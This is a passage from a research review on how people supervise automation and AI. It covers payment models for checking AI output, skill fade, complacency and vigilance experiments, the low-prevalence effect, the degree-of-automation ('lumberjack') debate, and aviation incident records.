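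They then gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with an AI's help. One group earned six pence for each correct answer. A second earned three pence, plus three more if they had solved the image themselves. The third earned three pence, plus six for solving an image themselves when the AI's confidence was low. Accuracy was 64.3 percent in the first group, 63.2 percent in the second and 65.3 percent in the third, which also relied less on the AI when it was wrong. But the third group classified only about 23.6 images each, against 25.4 in the first. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 15 correct answers per person in the third group and 16 in the first, so the targeted bonus made people more careful but reduced their output. The AI was equally accurate in all three groups, so the experiment doesn't test whether the necessary bonus grows as 1/p.

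### Supervisors who misjudge the machine

The checkers in these models know how often the AI is wrong, but the worker in Qi and Wang's model may misjudge it. She splits her time between reviewing and starting new projects. If she judges the AI's reliability correctly, she stops reviewing once it reaches t₀/(1 + t₀), where t₀ is the time it takes to set up a project. This threshold is 50 percent when setup takes one unit of time and 99 percent when it takes 99 units, so a worker who can start new projects quickly has more reason to skip the review.

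In the earlier example, a worker who overrated the AI stopped reviewing too soon and completed fewer successful projects than she would have alone. In the model, improving the AI while her degree of overconfidence stays the same can also lower her output, which is the "scaling paradox" of the paper's title. A very weak AI leaves her output about the same. As the AI improves, she cuts her reviews faster than its success rate rises, until she stops reviewing altogether at a success rate of 21 percent. Further improvements raise her output, but she would do better without the AI whenever its success rate is between about 12 and 32 percent.

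Underrating the AI does less damage than overrating it. The worker spends too long on reviews, but her output still rises as the AI improves, though more slowly. Her employer may gain, because it pays for the AI on every project and so wants more review per project than she would choose. Correcting her beliefs could therefore reduce the employer's profit. Correcting workers who overrate the AI is more clearly worthwhile.

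### Skill that fades

Checking less today may also make a supervisor worse at checking tomorrow. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, uses a model of this from Singh and colleagues. Let h be the share of cases that a person works through properly instead of just approving, and π the AI's failure rate. Her skill grows at a rate φ·π·h, because she learns only from cases where the AI fails, and fades at a rate γ·(1 − h). To keep her skill constant, she must work through at least

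h = γ / (φ·π + γ)

of the cases. As π falls, this share rises towards 1. With Bauer's values for radiology (π = 0.10, φ = 0.40 and γ = 0.45), a radiologist has to work through 92 percent of scans. If the AI failed on 1 percent of scans instead of 10, she would have to work through 99 percent, which leaves almost nothing for the AI to save.

Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, chose these values as illustrations rather than estimating them. Some evidence suggests that skill fades. In an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which endoscopists found adenomas fell from 28.4 percent before they had worked with an AI system to 22.4 percent afterwards. Other researchers dispute that the AI caused the drop. Even if it did, the study provides little evidence of how much practice would have prevented it.

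This result depends on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. Bauer tests the assumption by letting people learn a fraction κ as much from a correct case as from a failure. At κ = 0.5, the radiologist's share falls from 92 to 67 percent. The share still rises as failures become rarer, but in the formula it never exceeds about 69 percent, so the effect of reliability nearly disappears. At κ = 1, the share is 53 percent regardless of the AI's reliability.

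Bauer thinks κ is close to zero and cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. But the study measures how far bad advice misleads people, not how much they learn from checking good advice. A radiologist who reads a scan without the AI would probably learn from it whether or not the AI would have been right. She may learn little if nobody tells her whether she was right, but that would be due to the lack of feedback rather than the AI's reliability. For unaided practice, κ is probably much closer to 1 than Bauer assumes, and the amount of practice she needs may hardly depend on how reliable the AI is.

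### Calculation or inattention

The payment models assume that the supervisor knows the failure rate and adjusts to it, which becomes less plausible as failures become rarer. An AI with an error rate of 0.1 percent has a 37 percent chance of getting 1,000 items in a row right, and a checker who misses an error may never learn of it.

If supervisors calculate how much to check, higher stakes should make up for higher reliability. In the bonus formula only the product b·p matters, so a supervisor should check just as hard when she has ten times as much to lose and the machine fails a tenth as often. She should also check more as soon as a credible source tells her that the machine has become less reliable. A purely attentional account predicts a smaller response to either change. For example, the vigilance decrement should still lower her detection of rare signals after a long watch, even if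 she knows the stakes and is highly motivated to catch them.

A calculating supervisor should also save her effort for the cases where the machine is most likely to be wrong, whereas a tired one should get worse on all of them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, which fits calculation better than fatigue. But people who defer to a confident machine would also put in less effort on those cases, so the pattern alone doesn't show that they weighed the effort of checking against the risk of error. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a similar model, in which effort falls as AI accuracy rises, and tests it on 181 recruiters.

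Complacency appears when people have other tasks to do, but that doesn't help much either in deciding whether checking less is rational. Parasuraman and Manzey explain it by competition for attention, while in a rational model people check less because looking at the machine takes time from those other tasks. Fatigue and boredom are similarly hard to interpret. If they count as part of the burden of checking, almost any decline in checking can be called rational after the fact. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to measure the burden separately, for instance by finding out how much people want to be paid for another half hour of watching, and then predict from it how much they will check.

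## Laboratory experiments on monitoring for rare failures

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test for the Royal Air Force to find out why radar operators missed more submarines late in a watch. People watched a pointer step round a blank dial once a second and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed roughly 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour of a two-hour session, and about a quarter in each later half hour. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. The participants had no automation to rely on and no other work to do, and the double jumps were as frequent at the end as at the start. The test therefore shows how performance changes with time on watch, but not how it changes when signals become rarer or when a machine usually deals with them.

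### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

Most later work on complacency starts from an experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the set-up in detail. On a simple flight simulator, each person had to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick, pump fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watch four gauges for engine malfunctions, all at the same time. The joystick and fuel tasks were always manual, but the gauge task was automated.

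Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer shifted away from its normal position. If the automation worked, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. If the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable.

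For half the participants, the automation caught malfunctions at a constant rate, 14 of every 16 for some and 9 of every 16 for the others. For the other half, its reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Both halves therefore faced the same number of malfunctions that the automation missed, on average, but participants caught 82 percent of these when reliability varied and only 33 percent when it was constant.

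People with constant automation and people with varying automation caught about the same share of malfunctions in the first ten minutes, but after that the varying group caught more. Both groups did equally well at the joystick and fuel tasks, so the varying group hadn't neglected those tasks to watch the gauges. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off without warning. The constant group then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the varying group. The experimenters proposed that when a device behaves the same way each time, people form a fixed view of it early and stop revising it.

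In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They caught nearly every failure, and the automation's reliability made no difference. This helps to explain an earlier null result from Thackray and Touchstone (1989), whose participants also had only one task. They watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours, some with a computer aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed twice, and people who had it detected the conflicts about as well as people who didn't.

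The 1993 experiment found no statistically significant difference in monitoring between people whose automation caught 14 of 16 malfunctions and people whose automation caught 9, which Parasuraman and colleagues found somewhat surprising. It is therefore not evidence that more reliable automation makes people worse supervisors, though it could easily have missed a moderate difference because it divided only 24 people among four groups. It does show that people can miss most automation failures even when the automation fails on nearly half of all malfunctions. If both constant-reliability groups missed two thirds of these failures, about 4.7 malfunctions every ten minutes went undetected by both the person and the automation in the less reliable condition, and about 1.3 in the more reliable one.

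### Experiments that varied reliability

Later experiments did find that people miss a larger share of failures when automation is more reliable. May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) found that people caught more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than people who had no automation. Rarity alone may explain some of that gap, since people without automation have to find every malfunction themselves and so see them more often. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) also found complacency more likely with highly reliable automation, particularly when nobody had told people how it behaved.

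*Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012) provides the most useful figures for calculating total harm. In the experiment, 65 engineering students used a newer version of the same flight simulator for 30 minutes. Four groups of 13 had an alarm that lit up when a gauge went wrong, although the student still had to find the gauge and reset it. A fifth group had no alarm. The alarm's reliability differed between groups, and its only errors were failures to signal a malfunction. Each group faced a total of 624 malfunctions, and the published percentages imply the following counts.

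| Alarm reliability | Malfunctions without an alarm | Of these, missed by the students | Miss rate | Missed per 1,000 malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 195 | 49 | 25% | 79 |
| 75% | 156 | 46 | 29% | 74 |
| 87.5% | 78 | 33 | 42% | 53 |
| 93.75% | 39 | 19 | 49% | 30 |

The miss rate nearly doubled from the least reliable alarm to the most reliable, but the number of missed malfunctions fell by more than half. Both trends are uncertain, because the differences in miss rate were not statistically significant and the table leaves out any malfunctions that the alarm signalled but the student failed to fix. When those are included, the four groups performed about equally well in the last ten minutes. The data are consistent with harm falling or staying flat as reliability rises, but there is no sign that harm increases.

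Onnasch and colleagues also tracked the students' eyes. Students with the two best alarms spent less time looking at the gauges and more on the joystick task. They underrated their alarms, on average judging the 87.5 percent alarm to be 80 percent reliable and the 93.75 percent alarm to be 87 percent reliable. Their behaviour therefore looks more like the sensible reallocation of attention that the rational models predict than like excessive trust. Students with the worst alarm spent more and more time on the gauges, just like the students without an alarm, and lost their early lead on the joystick task.

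Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 22 studies of automation that diagnoses problems for people and found that the joint performance of person and machine rose steadily with reliability. Below a reliability of about 70 percent, people did worse with the automation than without it. Onnasch and colleagues' results partly support that threshold, because their students kept up their performance with the worst alarm only by working harder. The 70 percent figure is an average over many tasks and marks where automation starts to be useful. It isn't the point of maximum danger, because performance in the pooled data was even worse at lower reliabilities.

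### Nearly perfect machines

All of these machines failed often. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested reliability closer to that of real equipment. In two studies, people flew manually while watching several simulated aircraft displays for failures. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well, and at realistic levels their monitoring was severely impaired. They also did worse when the displays were harder to interpret. This is the most direct laboratory evidence that the miss rate keeps rising at high reliability.

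People's monitoring declined as they gained experience with the system over three sessions in which the automation failed only once. This fits the finding in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that experts also become complacent and that simple practice doesn't cure it. Bailey's dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), also found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation were poorer monitors. This doesn't show that trust caused the misses, because a reliable machine could both raise trust and make people less likely to expect failures.

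Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had earlier used a single failure in half-hour sessions. When the monitoring was complex, fewer people noticed a failure near the end of the session than near the beginning, so the vigilance decrement can add to the effect of reliability. *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* reports a simulation in which people responded to alerts from a system that had low reliability, had high reliability or made just one error. Nobody in the single-error group rejected the one wrong alert, a miss rate of 100 percent, though the mistake was accepting the system's report rather than failing to look.

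When each person sees only one failure, an experiment needs many people, and researchers can't tell whether someone who missed the failure is a poor monitor in general or was unlucky. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 192 people in simulated air traffic control. Some had software that highlighted aircraft in conflict, some had software that resolved the conflicts, and some had both. The automation failed once for each person. The miss rate was 42 percentage points higher among people with only the highlighting software than among people with only the resolving software. Compared with the resolving-only group, people with both had a miss rate 8 points lower when only the resolving software failed and 15 points higher when both failed.

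Bowden and colleagues concluded that people had come to rely on the highlights to know where to look. When a highlight is missing, the conflict is left unresolved and people lose the cue that would have drawn their attention to it. People can therefore miss failures at very different rates on two machines that fail equally often.

### Rare targets in visual search

Research on visual search provides many more observations of how rarity affects detection. Searchers view images one at a time, such as X-rays of bags, and decide whether each contains a target. The prevalence of targets is the share of images that contain one, and it corresponds to the machine's failure rate. In a simulated baggage task by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, cutting prevalence from 50 percent to 1 percent raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence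 effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe miss rates rising from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent or more when only prevalence changes. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

Mackworth's vigilance decrement does not fully explain why people miss rare targets. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, vigilance experiments use brief signals that are gone if the watcher looks away, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. When people search for a common target and a rare one in the same session, they also miss the rare one more often, although fatigue alone should make them miss both. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* extended this result to displays that people search continuously.

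Researchers disagree about whether rarity makes people less able to tell targets from harmless objects (a loss of sensitivity) or only makes them demand more evidence before reporting a target (a shift of threshold). Suppose a baggage screener misses 10 percent of weapons and wrongly stops 10 percent of harmless bags. If she raises her threshold while her sensitivity stays the same, then by the standard calculation she could miss 35 percent of weapons and wrongly stop only 1.5 percent of harmless bags. Among 10,000 bags with 100 weapons, she would miss 35 weapons instead of 10 but stop about 145 harmless bags instead of 990. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how much worse a missed weapon is than a needless search.

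Most of the evidence favours a shifted threshold. Caruso and colleagues report that an earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz found a change in the threshold but not in sensitivity. People may also have a second threshold, for how long they search before giving up. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) argues against this second explanation for moving displays.

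Feedback seems to make people more reluctant to report rare targets. In experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells, this reluctance grew only when people learned after each answer whether it was right. They learn that targets are rare from a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers. A supervisor who sees a machine's output turn out fine day after day learns in much the same way that failures are rare.

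Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried to reverse the effect by adding extra displays with feedback. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the original displays. Either all or half of the 50 extra displays contained a T. With these added, the students found more of the original Ts without raising more false alarms, which suggests better sensitivity. They also took longer to decide that a T was absent, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. In a later experiment with eye tracking, the extra targets drew people's eyes towards objects with similar features, but people inspected no more objects and did not change their threshold.

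These results don't necessarily contradict the threshold account. A change can reverse an effect without undoing its cause, and the false alarm rate in the first experiment was only about 1 percent, so a small shift in threshold would have been hard to detect. But if Becker and colleagues are right about guidance, telling supervisors to be less trusting may not be enough. They would also need to know what a failure looks like. In the experiments, detection improved mainly for targets that resembled the extra ones.

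### Noticing that a machine has got worse

Supervisors also have to notice when a machine's reliability changes. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people checked an automated inspector that looked for scratches on phone screens. The inspector started out either 75 or 90 percent reliable, and its reliability then stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without notice. People pressed a button when they thought it had got worse. After 100 screens, it took a drop of about 4.6 points for half the people to press the button if the inspector had started at 90 percent, but only 2.5 points if it had started at 75 percent.

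People with the less reliable inspector also raised more false alarms, so that result may not show complacency. The fitted equations imply that, when nothing had changed, a typical person would report a decline 31 percent of the time with the 75 percent inspector and 9 percent of the time with the 90 percent one. With a real drop of 5 percentage points, those figures rise to 68 and 55 percent. So people with the better machine were slower to report a decline, but no worse at telling a real one from none. Their task was also easier, because a drop from 90 to 85 percent raises the number of errors by half, while a drop from 75 to 70 percent raises it by only a fifth.

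What people say about a machine may not reveal whether they have noticed a change in its reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), people used an automated aid whose reliability rose or fell and got immediate feedback on their performance. Their trust did not follow the changes in reliability, but they performed better when the aid was more reliable.

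### From miss rates to total harm

In nearly all experiments that measured both how often failures occur and how often people miss them, total harm falls as failures become rarer. In visual search, people who miss 10 percent of targets at a prevalence of 50 percent miss 50 targets per 1,000 images, while people who miss 40 percent at a prevalence of 1 percent miss only 4. The drop is smaller when prevalence falls only to 10 percent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that miss rates can reach 40 percent at that prevalence, which would mean 40 missed targets per 1,000 images. Because these figures come from different experiments, total misses could still rise modestly at some prevalence in between, but a dramatic rise is unlikely.

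This is because people already miss so much when failures are common. In Onnasch and colleagues' experiment, students with the worst alarm missed 25 percent of its failures. The best alarm failed a fifth as often, so students using it would have missed fewer failures in total even if they had ignored the gauges completely. They missed about half of its failures, so a further improvement that cut those failures by more than half would also reduce the number missed. People who supervise a machine while doing other work are thus closer to the inattentive supervisor, for whom harm keeps falling as reliability rises, than to the alert one.

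A sharp peak in harm is more plausible for supervisors who have no other task. People in the gauges-only experiment caught almost every failure, so their detection rate could drop a lot. If such a supervisor missed 2 percent of failures, then became complacent and missed all of them once the machine failed a tenth as often, harm would rise fivefold. No experiment here shows that happening, and Mackworth's watchers, who also had a single task, missed about a quarter of faint signals after half an hour. But test drivers and night-shift operators are often in roughly this position, and we can learn little about them from experiments in which people juggle three tasks.

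Laboratory machines also fail far more often than most machines that people supervise. The better automation in the 1993 experiment failed every five minutes. At 30 miles an hour, Google's 2017 test cars would have gone roughly 190 hours between disengagements, more than 2,000 times as long. Experiments with a single failure come closer to real conditions, but participants use the machine for an hour or two rather than for months without incident. At one failure every 190 hours, an experimenter would need nearly 19,000 hours of supervised driving to observe 100 failures.

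## Pooled experiments on the degree of automation and recovery from failure

The experiments on reliability kept the machine's job the same and varied how often it failed. Another group of experiments varied how much of the job the machine did, from pointing out a problem to dealing with it, and tested how people coped when it failed. The usual result is that the more of a task a machine does, the more it helps while it works and the worse people do when it fails. The psychologist Christopher Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

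### The four stages

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a monitor at the first stage watches a patient's vital signs and alerts the nurse to abnormal ones. At the second stage, software diagnoses the patient from these signs. At the third, it recommends a drug and a dose, and at the fourth, an automatic pump gives the drug.

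A machine can also do more or less within a stage. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives the example of a system that helps pilots avoid collisions. To help them assess the situation, it could display all nearby aircraft or only the most threatening one. To help them decide, it could offer a choice between climbing and turning left, or tell them to climb. The degree of automation is higher if the machine covers later stages or does more within a stage. This only lets us rank systems, and some pairs can't be ranked. For example, there is no way to tell whether a machine that makes the whole diagnosis but suggests no treatments is more or less automated than one that makes no diagnosis but suggests a few treatments.

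Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared several degrees of automation on one task. They had 56 engineering students look after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, the student had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand until it was fixed. One group had no help. The second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, the third had one that also listed what to do, and the fourth had one that did everything itself once the student confirmed its plan.

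The aids improved performance and reduced workload to an extent that depended on their degree of automation. When the aid stopped working completely, only students who had used the most automated one had trouble doing the task by hand. But the type of aid did not affect how likely students were to accept a wrong diagnosis without checking it properly.

### Eighteen experiments together

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings. Tau is 1 if every step up in automation goes with a higher score, −1 if every step up goes with a lower score, and close to 0 if scores neither rise nor fall consistently. They averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether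 each average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the costs. The workload result just misses the usual 5 percent threshold. The results for breakdowns and situation awareness pass it only because the tests were one-tailed, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values to about .06 and .10. One-tailed tests are defensible when researchers have a clear prediction,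 but these two results are not conclusive.

The averages also don't show how large the effects are. Onnasch and her co-authors ranked one condition above another only if the difference was statistically significant in the original experiment, and otherwise counted them as tied. A tau of −1 could therefore come from a small decline or a severe one, and an experiment with too few participants could produce a tau of 0 even if the real effect was large. They chose this method because few of the original papers reported effect sizes.

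None of these measures is a miss rate, either. The breakdown measure covers cases where the automation stopped completely and people had to do its work by hand, so it mostly measures how well they coped. The situation awareness measure combines failures to notice a mistake with questionnaires and tests of what people knew about the current state of the system.

The individual experiments had conflicting results. With more automation, situation awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and showed no change in four. Automation reduced workload in six experiments but increased it in two. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people took over better after a breakdown if they had used an aid that acted by itself unless they vetoed it. They had apparently spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the aid gave them a fixed time to veto, so they may have been under different time pressure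 from the other group. Manzey and colleagues also point to strong practice effects.

Endsley and Kiris had earlier concluded that a medium degree of automation was best because it helped people while keeping them involved. The 2014 meta-analysis did not support this as a general rule. Each increase in the degree of automation seemed to add both benefits and drawbacks, so designers could not add even a little automation without some drawback.

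### Between analysing and choosing

Onnasch and her co-authors found that recovery from failure seemed to suffer especially when machines went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of machine, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. They explained this by the generation effect, the finding that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. Nurses must think about a patient's condition to choose a drug, but may not do so if they only approve a recommendation. They therefore advised designers to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery from failure is a serious concern.

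The −.90 rests on very little data. The taus for the individual experiments imply that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, with values of −.82 and −1. One was the life-support experiment, and the other came from the same three researchers. The meta-analysis also identified this boundary only after a search for something that could explain the differences between experiments.

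Better support comes from experiments where the machine gave wrong guidance instead of breaking down. Sarter and Schroeder tested how airline pilots in a simulator responded when ice formed on the wings or tail. One aid showed the pilots where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots using them did worse than pilots with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the aid was mistaken. Wrong information did more damage when the aid also recommended a response.

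Wickens describes a similar result from a simulated robotic arm, a simplified version of one NASA uses to train astronauts. Some people steered it by hand, some steered it along an orange guide line, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After several hours of practice and six trials with perfect automation, the system received the wrong coordinates, and the line led into a table. The warning of nearby hazards failed too. People who used the autopilot had performed best in routine trials but did worst when the coordinates were wrong. Those who steered along the guide line had done better in routine trials than those who steered by hand, and their performance suffered very little when the line was wrong.

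The air traffic experiment by Bowden and colleagues had the opposite result. People missed more failures with the highlighting software, the lower degree of automation, than with the resolving software. How visible a failure is may therefore sometimes matter more than how much of the task the machine does.

### The dispute over professionals

Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four experiments had used anyone else, and one of those had used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. In these four experiments, nearly all the taus were zero. The two exceptions, both for routine performance, were a tau of 1 in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with pilots and a tau of −.82 in an experiment where people planned routes for drones.

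Only one of the four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, contributed a tau for performance after a breakdown, and that tau was zero. The meta-analysis therefore had almost no evidence on how professionals recover from failures. It also included Sarter and Schroeder's experiment only under routine performance, so it left out their result for when the advice was wrong, which is probably the best evidence for the lumberjack effect in professionals.

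Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported an experiment with licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant control room. Eight crews worked with a computerised system that guided them through operating procedures, and each crew used it at four degrees of automation, the lowest of them manual. While a crew was testing the pressure relief valves, one stuck open. The procedure system could not continue, and the crew had to work out that they should close a second valve to block the leak. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the stuck valve a problem again.

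The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the stuck valve. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their strongest objection was that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns how people perform when the automation fails, but here a valve had failed while the procedure system worked as designed. One might even expect a more automated aid to help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also noted that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could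 not show whether more automation improved it while making recovery worse.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered the first objection by arguing that the automation had failed from the crew's point of view, because the stuck valve left the conditions for the next step unmet and the system stopped. They developed the argument in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which uses aviation incidents to show that a narrow definition of failure leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice. Automation often works as designed but on bad sensor data, as the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot did when it followed incorrect positions. Few experiments test failures of this kind. Kanaan and Donmez sorted 93 failures from studies of driving automation and found only two studies that tested them.

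Endsley joined the dispute in 2024. She largely sided with Wickens but agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning that the stuck valve was a fair example of how automation fails. Her most serious criticism was that a valve stuck open in all four of each crew's scenarios, so it would hardly have surprised them after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions, and that the crews had not simply learned the answer, since some never found the right valve to close and others found it late.

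Randomising the order prevents practice from favouring one degree of automation, but it cannot make the later failures surprising. With eight crews and four degrees, only about two crews at each degree would have faced their first stuck valve. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence of how crews handle a fault they have some reason to expect, but very weak evidence of how they handle a first failure after a long period without trouble.

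The critics also thought that eight crews were too few to detect an effect. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis, its chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, at 94 percent. This makes a large effect unlikely in those scenarios, though a smaller one could still matter in a nuclear plant.

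The finding on situation awareness is harder to accept. After each scenario, operators rated how important various measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no measure of situation awareness is well established for this kind of work, and that the 2014 meta-analysis had also included many indirect measures. Both points are fair, but they only show that the evidence is weak on both sides.

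The operators said they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because the operators may have disliked the system or been unused to it. The psychologist Shayne Loft, in another 2024 commentary, thought it deserved more weight. Experts adjust how they work to keep their performance steady, so they may notice that they are close to their limits before their performance drops.

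Loft also suggested why laboratory results might not carry over to professionals. In most experiments, failures come at random, so people can learn only how often they happen. In the aviation and military settings he has observed, failures depend on the circumstances, and experienced operators learn when to expect them. They could then be ready when a failure is likely without being very vigilant the rest of the time.

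Wickens and his co-authors consider it an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex work, while Jamieson and Skraaning say that there is so far no reliable pattern in realistic settings. These positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Later work still relies on the 2014 meta-analysis. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, published in 2025, cites it as the main summary of the evidence.

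### What this says about reliability

Writers often use research on the degree of automation to support claims about reliability. For example, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of studies on automation that explains itself, lists research on levels of automation among the work that leads to the automation conundrum. It then states the conundrum in terms of reliability and robustness.

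Giving a machine more of a task affects total harm differently from making it more reliable. If the machine takes over more of the task but fails as often as before, any rise in the miss rate increases total harm. Higher reliability reduces the number of failures, which can offset a rise in the miss rate. The lumberjack effect could therefore make a system more dangerous even if increasing reliability does not.

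Many real upgrades change both the degree of automation and its reliability. Suppose an aid that recommends actions fails on 10 of every 1,000 occasions, and its supervisor misses 2 of those failures. A new version carries out the actions itself and fails on 5 of every 1,000 occasions, but the supervisor misses 3. Harm has risen by half, and her miss rate has gone from 20 to 60 percent. Comparing the two versions can't show whether she misses more because failures are rarer or because she no longer does the work. An experimenter would have to test both designs at both levels of reliability to find out.

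Reliability also affects whether a higher degree of automation is worth having. Suppose it brings an extra benefit B on each occasion when the machine works and causes extra damage C on each occasion when it fails. It is worthwhile on average if

r·B > (1 − r)·C.

At a reliability of 0.9, more automation is worthwhile only if the extra damage from a failure (C) is less than 9 times the extra benefit from a success (B). At 0.99, the limit is 99 times. Higher reliability therefore strengthens the case for more automation, unless it also makes people so much worse at recovering that C grows faster than failures become rare. The meta-analysis can't show whether more automation is worthwhile for a particular machine, because its rankings don't provide values for B or C.

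The explanations for these results apply to rising reliability better than the numbers do. Loss of practice, for example, can follow from either a higher degree of automation or higher reliability. Trust may be another explanation. In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), people took over less well when they trusted the automation more than they usually did, though only if their trust was average or high to begin with. A machine that seldom fails could raise trust, but the result doesn't show how much a given improvement in reliability would raise it.

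People recover less well from failures when automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action, but rising reliability has no obvious equivalent to that step. A person's job changes when the machine starts making the choice, but not when its reliability rises from 98 to 99 percent. For the same reason, the debate over whether a medium degree of automation is best is irrelevant to whether harm peaks at intermediate reliability.

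## What aviation records and cockpit studies show

Most of the people in the experiments so far were students. Airline pilots are trained, supervise equipment that rarely fails, and may die if they miss a failure. If the problem affected only inexperienced people with little at stake, pilots should largely avoid it.

### Incident reports and accident lists

An early definition of complacency comes from NASA's confidential reporting system, where pilots and air traffic controllers can describe mistakes and near misses without being punished. Gawron (2019) quotes the definition in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*. It describes complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

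Jones and Endsley went through 143 of these reports from 1986 to 1992 to find out how pilots had lost situation awareness. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because another task had distracted the pilot. This agrees with the laboratory finding that complacency appears when other work competes for attention. But pilots may let another task distract them because they trust the autopilot, so finding distraction in a report doesn't rule out complacency.

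Incident reports can't supply a miss rate, because pilots report only what they eventually noticed. In 1996, a team at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, found incorrect settings in 28 percent of reports. It found a lack of mode awareness, meaning that the crew didn't know what the automation was set to do, in only 6 percent. The team had expected to find this lack of awareness more often, and suggested that people have trouble reporting something they were unaware of.

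Accident reviews have the opposite bias, since they start from failures that weren't caught. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists 26 accidents and incidents involving automation. Endsley later sorted them by type of problem, counting some cases under more than one type. In 58 percent, the pilots were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. In 36 percent they had trouble operating the automation, and in 27 percent they were confused about what it was doing. Wrong modes or accidental disengagements played a part in 38 percent, and faulty input data in only 8 percent.

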